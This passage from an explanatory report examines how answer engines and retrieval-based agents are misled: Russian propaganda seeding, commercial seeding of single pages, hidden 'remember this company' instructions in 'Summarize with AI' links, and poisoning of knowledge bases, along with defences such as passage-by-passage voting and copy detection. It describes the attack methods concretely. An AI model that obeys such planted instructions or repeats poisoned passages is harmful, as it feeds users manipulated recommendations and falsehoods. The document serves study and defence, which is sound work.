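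That argument is good evidence against the idea that the network has corrupted chatbots in general, but weaker evidence about seeding through search, because an operation that republishes everything will fill many voids without aiming at them. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russian affairs, argues that the findings do not contradict NewsGuard's, since propaganda does best where reliable data are scarce. In reliability terms, the two explanations are compatible because the false page is the root cause, and the lack of competing pages is a coupling factor that exposes many answer engines to it at once.

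The evidence about what the operators intended is mixed. NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" that they set out to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that the idea was circulating, but Dougan does not run TigerWeb. Viginum found that the network uses techniques to rank higher in search results, which would help it reach people as well as machines. The network began in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so it was probably not created to influence chatbots. Its tiny readership could mean that it is written for machines,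 or that it is bad at attracting people. Alyukov and colleagues point out that propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, including the need to justify their budgets.

### The audits of 2026

More recent audits have mostly looked beyond the Pravda network. In July the British think tank Demos tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The EU and the US have both sanctioned the foundation. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products, and asked the models about them in English, German and French.

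In 16.6% of 3,000 responses, the models endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9% they discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claim in some way. These rates may not apply to the chatbots most people use. OpenAI said that Demos had tested a model that was since retired and had been offered only to developers, and Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but objects that this doesn't prove Russia set up the sites to manipulate AI.

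GDI's audit, published in October, used newer models and deliberately chose data voids, where reliable coverage is missing. Its rates of about 70% would therefore be far too high as an estimate for ordinary questions about the war. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered a broader range of news topics and found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. In a separate NewsGuard audit of pro-Kremlin falsehoods, Claude repeated 15% of them when the questions sounded like those of typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time.

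The Pravda sites themselves now seem to appear less often than the early reports suggested. ISD found two links to them in 300 responses, and chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries in NDR's test. But chatbots still send readers to the sites. Channel 24's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* cites web traffic data showing that Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to News Pravda in the last three months of 2025. Because the site has so few readers, that may be a small number of people.

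The problem has persisted into 2026, though the Pravda network, which made it well known, is only one of several sources. Current models still repeat Russian claims when their searches return little else, and they differ considerably in how clearly they warn the user.

### Several products, one origin

Similar average error rates do not show that chatbots fail on the same claims. Ten chatbots could each repeat a different third of the false claims.

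NewsGuard reports cases in which several chatbots failed on the same question. Besides the six that accepted the Truth Social story, four said that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited Pravda articles for it. Independent failures could explain the count of six. If each chatbot independently repeated a claim a third of the time, six or more of the ten would do so on about one prompt in 13, or roughly three of NewsGuard's 45. The shared citations to Pravda are better evidence of a common cause, but NewsGuard did not name the chatbots, and its examples do not establish that any two of them used the same page.

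Alyukov's team found no such overlap in citations. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to their study, shows that five of the 13 questions led to Pravda citations, and only one product cited the network on each. Copilot cited it in all eight attempts on three questions, while the other three chatbots never cited it on those questions. A seeded page can therefore mislead one product consistently without reaching its competitors, perhaps because they use different search indexes or rank the results differently. Several chatbots did support false claims in response to the same questions, but without citing the network as a common source.

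When ISD researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited the same English article each time, an RT piece reposted by an obscure Azerbaijani site. All three answers came from one product, however. Demos found evidence of a shared source across companies, since all five models it tested cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice favourably. The overall rates do not show whether the models went wrong on the same questions.

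The Volnoye question comes closest to a common-mode failure. Models from two companies repeated the same claim, and both attributed it to Russia's Ministry of Defence. They probably drew on different pages, since Claude cited Sputnik and TASS and GDI never saw Mistral use either. A reader comparing the links could have mistaken two copies of one ministry statement for independent reports. The failure was also inconsistent, since some of Mistral's eight answers to the question said there was no evidence for the claim.

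This also limits what blocking particular sites can achieve. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the claim was evidently still available from sites not on the list.

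## One web page, several answer engines: commercial seeding

Seeding can work with a single page, although the Pravda network publishes thousands of articles a day. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, put a post on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said the rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had let him use their names.

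Within 24 hours, two Google products, the Gemini app and AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of search results), were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated the claim too. Claude did not, and Gizmodo could not tell whether it was better at rejecting unreliable pages or just slower to find this one.

Germain says that Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked about hot dogs, AI Overviews answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for eating them competitively. The correction may not have extended far beyond hot dogs. Germain had also written a fake page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. After the BBC published his story, a Scientific American interviewer searched for the topic while talking to him, and AI Overviews named two of the officers he had invented.

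A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take the title by publishing a page about a later contest, but the chatbot she asked still named Germain. By then, several other pages that mentioned his claim had filled the data void, including the BBC article that called it false. He thinks this is why the chatbot still named him.

### From question to answer

Suppose the laboratory manager asks an answer engine where to buy acetone. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that usually follow. The engine rewrites her question as one or more searches, perhaps "best laboratory solvent suppliers 2026", and a search index returns candidate pages. A program called a reranker scores the pages for relevance and credibility, and the engine puts passages from the highest-scoring pages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with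 citations.

A supplier can try to influence each of these steps. A page titled "The 10 best laboratory solvent suppliers" matches the rewritten search better than a product catalogue does. A page on a well-known site may rank higher than the same page on a new one. Short passages that answer the question directly are easy for the model to reuse.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, reduces the process to two factors:

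P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

A page is exposed if it gets far enough for the model to consider it. Suppose the supplier's page has a 5% chance of exposure and, once exposed, a 20% chance of being cited, for a 1% chance overall. Better writing might double the chance of citation to 40%, which would raise the overall chance to 2%. Moving the page to a site that the engine searches heavily might instead raise the chance of exposure to 50%, and the overall chance to 10%.

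### Generative engine optimisation

Companies have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the similar practice of writing pages so that answer engines will cite them.

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). They collected 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each. For each of the 1,000 questions in their test set, they chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and gave all five pages to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. They measured a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the beginning.

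An unaltered page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search engine optimisation trick, lowered it to 17.7. In a smaller test on Perplexity, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

Marketers often quote the 40% figure, but in the main experiment Aggarwal and colleagues gave the model pages that Google had already found. The experiment therefore could not show whether rewriting a page helps an engine find it, and measured only the second factor in Tannenbaum's formula. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, rejects the claim that GEO generally increases visibility by 40%, because that was the best result on one measure in one set-up. Later studies found that the methods transfer poorly to other settings and that some rewriting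 makes a page harder to retrieve. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) notes that several later benchmarks also gave the model a fixed set of competing pages, and proposes publishing the rewritten pages on the real web instead.

When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the visibility of the page that Google had ranked fifth more than doubled, while the top page's visibility fell by 30%. They saw this as an opportunity for small businesses that cannot compete with large companies for search rankings, but the same method can also promote a page that ranked fifth because it was unreliable.

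### Planting an invented concept

Liu and colleagues tested the whole process on ten live answer engines. Six, including Doubao and DeepSeek, belong to the Chinese web, and four (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) belong to the English web. They first identified the sites each engine cited most, many of which let ordinary people post. Of 22 publishing platforms they tried, 15 made it fairly easy to open an account and publish.

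In April 2026, researchers posted articles about a concept they had made up on nine platforms that the answer engines favoured. Each article contained invented phrases or numbers, called markers, that the researchers could trace. Eight of the ten engines cited at least one article within a week. From the day an engine first cited one, it cited the articles in 62.9% of its answers about the concept and repeated a marker in 32.2%.

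Those eight engines each had nine pages to choose from, so they did not all read the same one. A follow-up test, in which the researchers published only three posts on each of ten more invented topics, comes closer to measuring how far a single author can reach with little work. On average, 4.9 of the ten engines cited at least one of the three posts during the week, and 4.5 repeated a marker. Results ranged from no engines for one topic to eight for another.

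Engines were harder to influence when people had already written about the subject. Only three cited the researchers' posts on an existing matter of opinion. Posts about an invented product, the case most like ordinary marketing, also reached only three engines. Even after the engines began citing these posts, only four of 85 answers repeated a marker.

The choice of site made a large difference. In five matched comparisons, the post on a favoured site always appeared in answers first. On one of the less favoured sites it took 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got none within a week. This seems to conflict with Germain's experience, since his page was also on his own site but worked in a day. His site may have had a better reputation with search engines. Also, nobody else had written about journalists eating hot dogs, while there was probably some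 competing material about the obscure places in the WordPress posts.

Answer engines can keep citing a seeded page after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues removed all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao, ByteDance's answer engine, still cited them on each of the next four days. An engine may keep an old copy or take time to update its index.

The researchers also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an imaginary microscopy technique. Within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five platforms, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. The researchers made only one purchase and verified the result on only one engine, so the test shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

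### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain's page copied a format that businesses already use, in which a company lists the best products in its field and puts its own first. According to PPC Land, people in the search industry had noticed by May 2025 that AI Overviews cited such lists as authoritative. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best" questions cited a list by a company that had ranked itself first. He does not name the study, so it is hard to know what kinds of questions it covered.

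Gizmodo describes some commercial examples. A maker of cannabis gummies got an AI product to say, falsely, that its sweets had no side effects. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came from press releases promoting the businesses they recommended.

A company's own website is more useful for influencing some answer engines than others. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the websites of the providers it was discussing, but 83% of Gemini's went to other sites, including 13% to Reddit. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI search engines generally favored independent sources over a brand's own pages. A self-published list may therefore work well on ChatGPT but poorly on Gemini, where a few forum posts might be more effective.

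Adding a sentence to a page that answer engines already retrieve could take less work than publishing a new one. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers* reports on a preprint from Cornell Tech in which 13 words of planted text put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents. If that result holds up, a single comment could be enough to plant a recommendation, but Truelogic's account is second-hand and the preprint had not been peer-reviewed.

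### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies try to influence an AI assistant before its user asks anything. Many assistants can store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to add themselves to this memory.

The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the visitor expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the instruction may affect its recommendations weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the click. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept such links.

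Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts concerned health or financial advice. Many had similar wording, and the researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, an npm package that adds the buttons to a website.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the instruction. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

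A planted memory affects fewer people than a seeded page because each user has to click the link. It can be more persistent for those who do, since it may influence answers to questions the seeded page would never have matched. If the laboratory manager clicked a solvent supplier's button, her assistant might favour that supplier whatever its searches returned. A colleague who asked the same question could get a different answer, and neither would find the reason in the cited pages. The manager would have to look through her assistant's saved memories.

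### How often engines cite the same page

If answer engines cited the same few pages, one seeded page could reach all of them. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two engines' citations with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each of their ten engines cited most often and found a mean overlap index of 0.201 between pairs. Two engines with that score would share about seven of their top 20 sites. Pairs that matched a Chinese-web engine with an English-web one generally shared fewer. Google AI and Grok overlapped much more, sharing eight of their top ten sites.

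Two answer engines can favour the same site without citing the same page in answer to the same question. In June 2026, Tannenbaum gave 15 identical prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. The mean overlap index between engines was 0.0265 for sites and 0.0079 for pages. In 84.9% of comparisons, two engines answering the same prompt cited no page in common. Answers from the same engine on consecutive days were about 42 times as similar as answers from different engines, so random variation does not explain the difference between engines.

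This test was small. All 15 prompts were about software for tracking a company's visibility in AI search, and Tannenbaum works for a company in that business. He also compared exact web addresses, so the same page would count twice if two engines added different tracking codes to its link. Tracking codes could not explain the low overlap between sites, though. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a much larger audit, also found little overlap. It counted 26,266 different sources in answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. The totals for the four engines add up to 27,264, so at most 998 sources, or under 4%, appeared in more than one engine's answers.

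Low overlap does not prove that the engines search different indexes. Few companies explain where their search results come from, and two engines that share a provider may rewrite the question differently or choose different pages from the results. Google's own products, for example, often select different pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. Tannenbaum cites an audit of 11,500 queries in which the average overlap between Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini was below 0.2. A shared provider is still a coupling factor, because a page missing from its index cannot reach any engine that relies only on that provider.

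For most questions, then, a single seeded page will probably not mislead agents on several different engines. The exception is questions about niche subjects, which suit seeding best. When only one page answers a question, every engine that finds an answer has to use it. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) put 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, to four AI systems and to Google. The AI systems cited quite different sites from Google, but for niche subjects they relied on the same small set of sources.

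The three-post experiment gives a rough idea of the risk in such cases. If the laboratory picked three of the ten engines at random, there would be about a 45% chance that at least two repeated the planted material at some point during the week. The chance on any one day would be lower, since an engine counted if it repeated a marker even once.

Low overlap can also make seeding harder to notice. The $14 purchase produced posts on five platforms. If three agents had each cited a different platform, the manager would have seen three separate websites in agreement.

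### Where marketing becomes deception

Much of GEO is ordinary editing. A supplier that states its prices clearly and quotes a real purity test helps both the engine and the customer. But an invented statistic counts as much as a true one in Aggarwal and colleagues' visibility score. In one of their examples, a sentence added to a page about robots reports "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement". The survey's checklist for GEO studies sensibly requires verified sources and disclosure, and prohibits hidden instructions.

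By that standard, Germain's contest is deceptive, and so is the fake medical study he found a company using to promote its product. Hiding an instruction behind a summary button is also deceptive, even if everything the company says about itself is true.

The self-published list is harder to judge. Visitors to a supplier's website can see who wrote the ranking and allow for that. An answer engine may present the ranking as its own, with the supplier's name visible only in a link that few people open. Readers can then be misled even if the supplier wrote nothing false.

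On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its spam policy's definition of spam. The old definition mentioned only deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). Google told eWeek that the change only clarified rules it already enforced (*Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*). Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

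Google prohibits hidden text, undisclosed paid links and large numbers of unoriginal pages made to influence rankings. It is unclear from those rules whether a company may publish one honest-looking list with itself at the top. Google also has a rule against outside content placed on a well-regarded site mainly to benefit from its ranking. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which may be one reason posts on established platforms do so well. But Google does not regard forums or press-release services as breaking the rule on outside content, and those are among the places where people seed their claims.

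Enforcement is difficult even where the rule is clear. Liu and colleagues point out that a paid post looks much like any other, and that a reader of the answer sees only the post's address. Clues such as near-identical posts appearing on several sites within minutes can justify a closer look, but they do not prove that anyone paid. Google's policy also applies only to Google Search, so a page Google removes can remain available to answer engines that use another index.

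## Poisoned knowledge bases and checks on sources

An organisation can keep seeded web pages away from its agents by letting them search only a knowledge base, a collection of documents it has chosen. The chemistry laboratory might fill one with safety data sheets, supplier catalogues and its own storage rules. But if all its agents search the same collection, anyone who can add or alter a document may be able to mislead them all.

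### How an agent finds a passage

The software splits the documents into passages, often of about 100 words each. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the manager asks how to store acetone, the software converts her question too and gives every passage a score:

score(Q, T) = similarity of f(Q) and g(T)

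Q is the question, T is a passage, and f and g are the programs that turn questions and passages into vectors. The model that writes the answer receives only the highest-scoring passages, typically five or ten.

The score depends on what a passage is about, not on whether it is true, and is usually computed without that model.

### A few texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a planted passage must score high enough for the software to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question will score very well but gives the model no answer to copy. The researchers therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one to support the false answer and one to make the whole passage resemble the question.

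The attacker in the paper's tests could not read the knowledge base or query the language model, and in the harder version also knew nothing about the embedding model. The attacker planted five passages for each target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The paper reports 90% as its general figure. The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4. Rewording the text and filtering out unnatural-sounding passages did not stop the attack.

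The result is less surprising than the comparison between five passages and 2.7 million suggests, because the model reads only the passages retrieved for it. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that the standard set-up retrieves five, so five successfully planted passages can fill every place. The 97% figure is strong evidence that an attacker can take over the search results for a chosen question, but much weaker evidence of what a model does when it sees true and false passages together.

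### Later attacks

Later researchers tested attacks under harder conditions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that an attacker could manipulate answers with only one planted passage per question. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write passages that still work after the system paraphrases and re-ranks them.

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) planted six differently worded passages for each of 2,982 questions and retrieved ten passages at a time. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models gave the attacker's answer 15% to 22% of the time, compared with about 1% without the attack.

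That is far below 90%, but Lee and Kim left more room for genuine passages and counted only exact matches. The 15% to 22% also understates the damage. When the researchers gave the model six planted passages and two correct ones, the share of correct answers fell by 16 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and the retriever. Many of the failures were refusals or wrong answers the attacker had not chosen. A refusal would only delay the manager's order, but any wrong storage class could be dangerous.

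Larger models were not clearly safer. The smallest model gave the attacker's answer least often, partly because it refused so many questions, and GPT-4o-mini gave it most often. None of the five models tested is a leading model of 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, a hidden instruction in one can change how it treats the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. The model answers the question once from each passage or small group of passages, and says "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. The software then combines the answers.

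For a multiple-choice question, it can count votes. Suppose the laboratory retrieves ten passages about a solvent's hazard class. Six support the correct answer (A), two support a wrong answer (B), and two don't support any answer.

| What the attacker alters | Votes for A | Votes for B | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One passage that supported A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Two passages that supported A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
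| One page that four of A's passages copy | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Each alteration takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so it reduces A's lead by two. A lead of four survives one altered passage, whatever the attacker writes in it, but two altered passages can produce a tie. An attacker who can only add passages has a harder task, because a new passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, and if the removed passage gave no answer, A's lead shrinks by only one.

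Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "class 3" and "it belongs in class 3". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, discards the rare ones and has the model answer again using only the remaining keywords. For short answers, it keeps a keyword if its count reaches three or a fifth of the number of passages that produced an answer, whichever is smaller. In the example, eight passages produced an answer, so the threshold is 1.6, and it keeps both A, with a count of six, and B, with a count of two. The final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so it doesn't show that A was more common.

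To certify an answer, the researchers work out every set of keywords that could survive an attack of a given size and check that the model answers correctly from each. A certified answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes within that limit. With Mistral-7B and one malicious passage added to the ten, they could certify 71% of answers to multiple-choice questions about recent news, but only 38% when the same kind of question needed a written answer. The other 62% of written answers were not necessarily wrong. In tests with two real attacks, the system answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 5% and 16% without the defence.

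The certificates are useful for comparing defences, but the laboratory could not issue one for a new question, because the procedure needs the correct answer and a clean set of passages. The guarantee is also weaker against someone who can alter existing passages, covering 59% of answers to multiple-choice questions instead of 71%.

### What the separation costs

Separating passages makes it harder to combine information. If acetone's hazard class is in one passage and the place where that class belongs is in another, neither passage alone is enough to answer the manager's question. Xiang and colleagues tested only short biographies and questions that a single passage could answer. With the keyword method, the quality score for biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 even without an attack. The system also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to respond.

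Studies disagree on whether keyword voting lowers accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B answered 71% of the written news questions correctly with keyword voting and 69% without it. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, reported 56% with it and 64% without. Xiang's team counted any response that contained the reference answer as correct, while Shen's had GPT-4o judge the responses, which may explain some of the difference.

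Shen and colleagues' own method, ReliabilityRAG, also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The software finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions between them and gives that set to the language model to read together. In the laboratory's example, it would select the six passages for A. If two sets are equally large, as in a four-to-four tie forced by an attacker, it chooses the one whose passages rank higher in the search.

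ReliabilityRAG gives the model whole passages instead of keywords, so it loses less information. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it answered 76% of the news questions correctly, compared with 77% for an undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. With a malicious passage at the top of the results, ReliabilityRAG scored 70%, compared with 49% for the undefended system and 68% for RobustRAG.

The method's mathematical guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages. It holds only when there are many passages and the contradiction detector makes few enough mistakes. If the detector were perfect, the method would tolerate any number of malicious passages below half.

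Later defences offer different guarantees. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for example, calculates a limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence.

A guarantee for some questions leaves many others open to attack. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested single-passage attacks against a defence of the RobustRAG type. The attack it proposes succeeded on 43%, 39% and 20% of questions from three collections, possibly because few of the other passages contained an answer. Under RobustRAG's rule for short answers, if only five passages yield an answer, the threshold falls to one, so a single planted passage can get its keyword accepted.

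Most of these comparisons use the attack success rate, the share of questions that get the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that defences can block some attacks but cause the attacker's answer to appear on other questions. They also found that changing the measure can change which defence looks best.

### Four passages from one page

The last row of the table shows a problem that better vote counting cannot solve. Four of A's six passages copy one page, perhaps a manufacturer's data sheet that several suppliers republish. If an attacker alters that page and the copies update, B wins by six votes to two. A typing error by the manufacturer could have the same result. Either way, one changed page corrupts four passages, twice as many as ReliabilityRAG's guarantee allows.

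Old copies that do not update would keep supporting A, but they would do harm if the original page was wrong from the start and the manufacturer later corrected it.

Suppose the software identified which passages were copies and counted each origin once. A would begin with three votes, one for the copied page and two for the others, and B would have two. Altering the copied page would still give B a three-to-two majority. Tracing copies would not have prevented this, but it would have shown beforehand that A led by only one vote, so one altered page could reverse the result. The agent could then have searched for more evidence or referred the question to the manager.

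### Finding the copies

News articles provide some evidence of how common copying is. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles for near-copies in other outlets. Their program broke each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked articles that shared enough of them. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a copy elsewhere, and would probably have linked more if it had searched the whole archive. Of the 150 linked pairs the researchers examined, most came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication, but in 27 the program had matched shared text such as a login page.

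They also tested whether models treat copies as extra evidence. They invented people and outlets so that the models had no other knowledge to rely on, then asked whether claims about those people were true. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. The somewhat larger phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report.

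A program that compares wording is good at finding reprints but very poor at finding rewrites. The one Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of articles edited the way a newspaper edits agency copy, but none of the 600 rewrites they made with three language models. Lee and Kim's word-overlap filter likewise caught every group of identical planted passages and none of the reworded groups.

Comparing meanings instead of words catches more rewrites, but it also flags genuine passages on the same subject. At one setting, Lee and Kim's filter caught 98.6% of the reworded groups but wrongly flagged 12.1% of pairs of genuine passages. If the laboratory retrieved ten genuine passages on one solvent, the filter would wrongly flag about five of the 45 possible pairs. A stricter setting caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and would wrongly flag fewer than one pair on average. If the software treats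 flagged passages as one source, it will miss some real confirmations.

Reworded copies can also be more persuasive than identical ones. In Lee and Kim's test, six identical passages led the model Qwen2.5-72B to the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time, while six reworded ones did so 22.8% of the time. Metales and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemini 2.5 Pro but the opposite in Llama 3.2, so the effect depends on the model. Attackers still have good reason to reword copies, because rewording also gets them past the simplest filter.

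Metales and colleagues had more success with an additional test, which measures how many of the people, places and organisations named in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. Independent reporting usually adds several new names, while a rewrite adds few. The test separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of the cases in which real outlets had reworked a common source.

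Using both methods, the researchers inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Comparing texts won't help if several outlets agree on a lie and each writes its own story.

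### Why it is not enough to tell the model

Someone who already knows that reports are copies could tell the model. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports came from one news agency story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, but phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted about as many as before. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that a general instruction to count repeated evidence once can also weaken evidence that is not a copy.

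One clinical trial often produces several papers, and medical researchers have a long-standing procedure for handling them. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link the papers and treat them as one study, while keeping the useful details from each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much weight to papers from the same trial, even when they could recognise the shared origin. Having a program group the passages by origin and count the origins is therefore safer than relying on the model to discount passages that share one.

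### Source reputation

ReliabilityRAG uses search rank as a measure of reputation, on the argument that search companies have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had rejected this measure because attackers can manipulate rankings. Each position is reasonable for some questions. Getting a false page to the top of the results is difficult for a popular subject, but Liu and colleagues' seeding experiment showed that a few posts can easily reach answer engines when nobody else has written about a topic.

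Relying on rank weakens the defence if the attacker gets a passage to the top. Shen and colleagues tested a version of ReliabilityRAG that handles 50 passages by repeatedly sampling a few, with higher-ranked ones more likely to be included. A malicious passage ended up in the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it ranked fiftieth and 61.4% when it ranked first. Mistral-7B answered about 72% of questions correctly with the malicious passage in fiftieth place and 55% with it in first.

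Anyone can attach a famous name to a false report, so the name is not a reliable guide either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source affects how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. A famous name can also make a lie less convincing. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, phi4 accepted 55% of the lies instead of 90%. Identical wording from three competitors may have made the reports less credible to the model, since it accepted 95% when reports under the same names were worded differently.

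Organisations can also keep a list of sites they trust, but they often share such lists. If a hundred laboratories use the same list, one wrongly approved site can mislead agents in all of them, whichever models they run. The agents will also all miss any reliable site left off the list. A laboratory that compiles its own list avoids inheriting other people's mistakes, but has to check the sites itself.

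### Signed documents

Publishers could sign documents digitally, as software companies sign packages. If the manufacturer signed its data sheet, the laboratory's software could detect an altered copy in the knowledge base or on a supplier's website. Signatures could also help the software count independent sources, since four passages signed by the same manufacturer have one origin.

But a signature proves who issued a document, not that its contents are correct, as LiteLLM's October release showed. The manufacturer can sign a sheet with the wrong hazard class. If a supplier rewrites the sheet, the new version has either no signature or the supplier's own, so the signature no longer links it to the manufacturer. If the laboratory rejected all unsigned documents, it could not use most of the web.

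The software has to verify the signature before the passage reaches the model, because a planted passage can include the words "signed by the manufacturer". RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do not check signatures, so their results don't show how much signing would help.

### A source of another kind

Most of the defences above compare retrieved passages with each other. Another approach is to compare them with something outside the knowledge base, and the easiest thing to test them against is what the model learned in training. AstuteRAG, one of five defences that *DenialRAG* (2026) evaluates, has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers.

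In Shen and colleagues' tests, this depended on both the subject and the model. With a malicious passage at the top of ten results, GPT-4o-mini with AstuteRAG lost only one percentage point of accuracy on Natural Questions, which are mostly about long-established facts, but 15 points on questions about recent news. Models have little information about recent events without retrieval. In Xiang and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B answered only 8% of news questions unaided. With Llama 3.2, however, accuracy fell from 62% to 9% even on Natural Questions.

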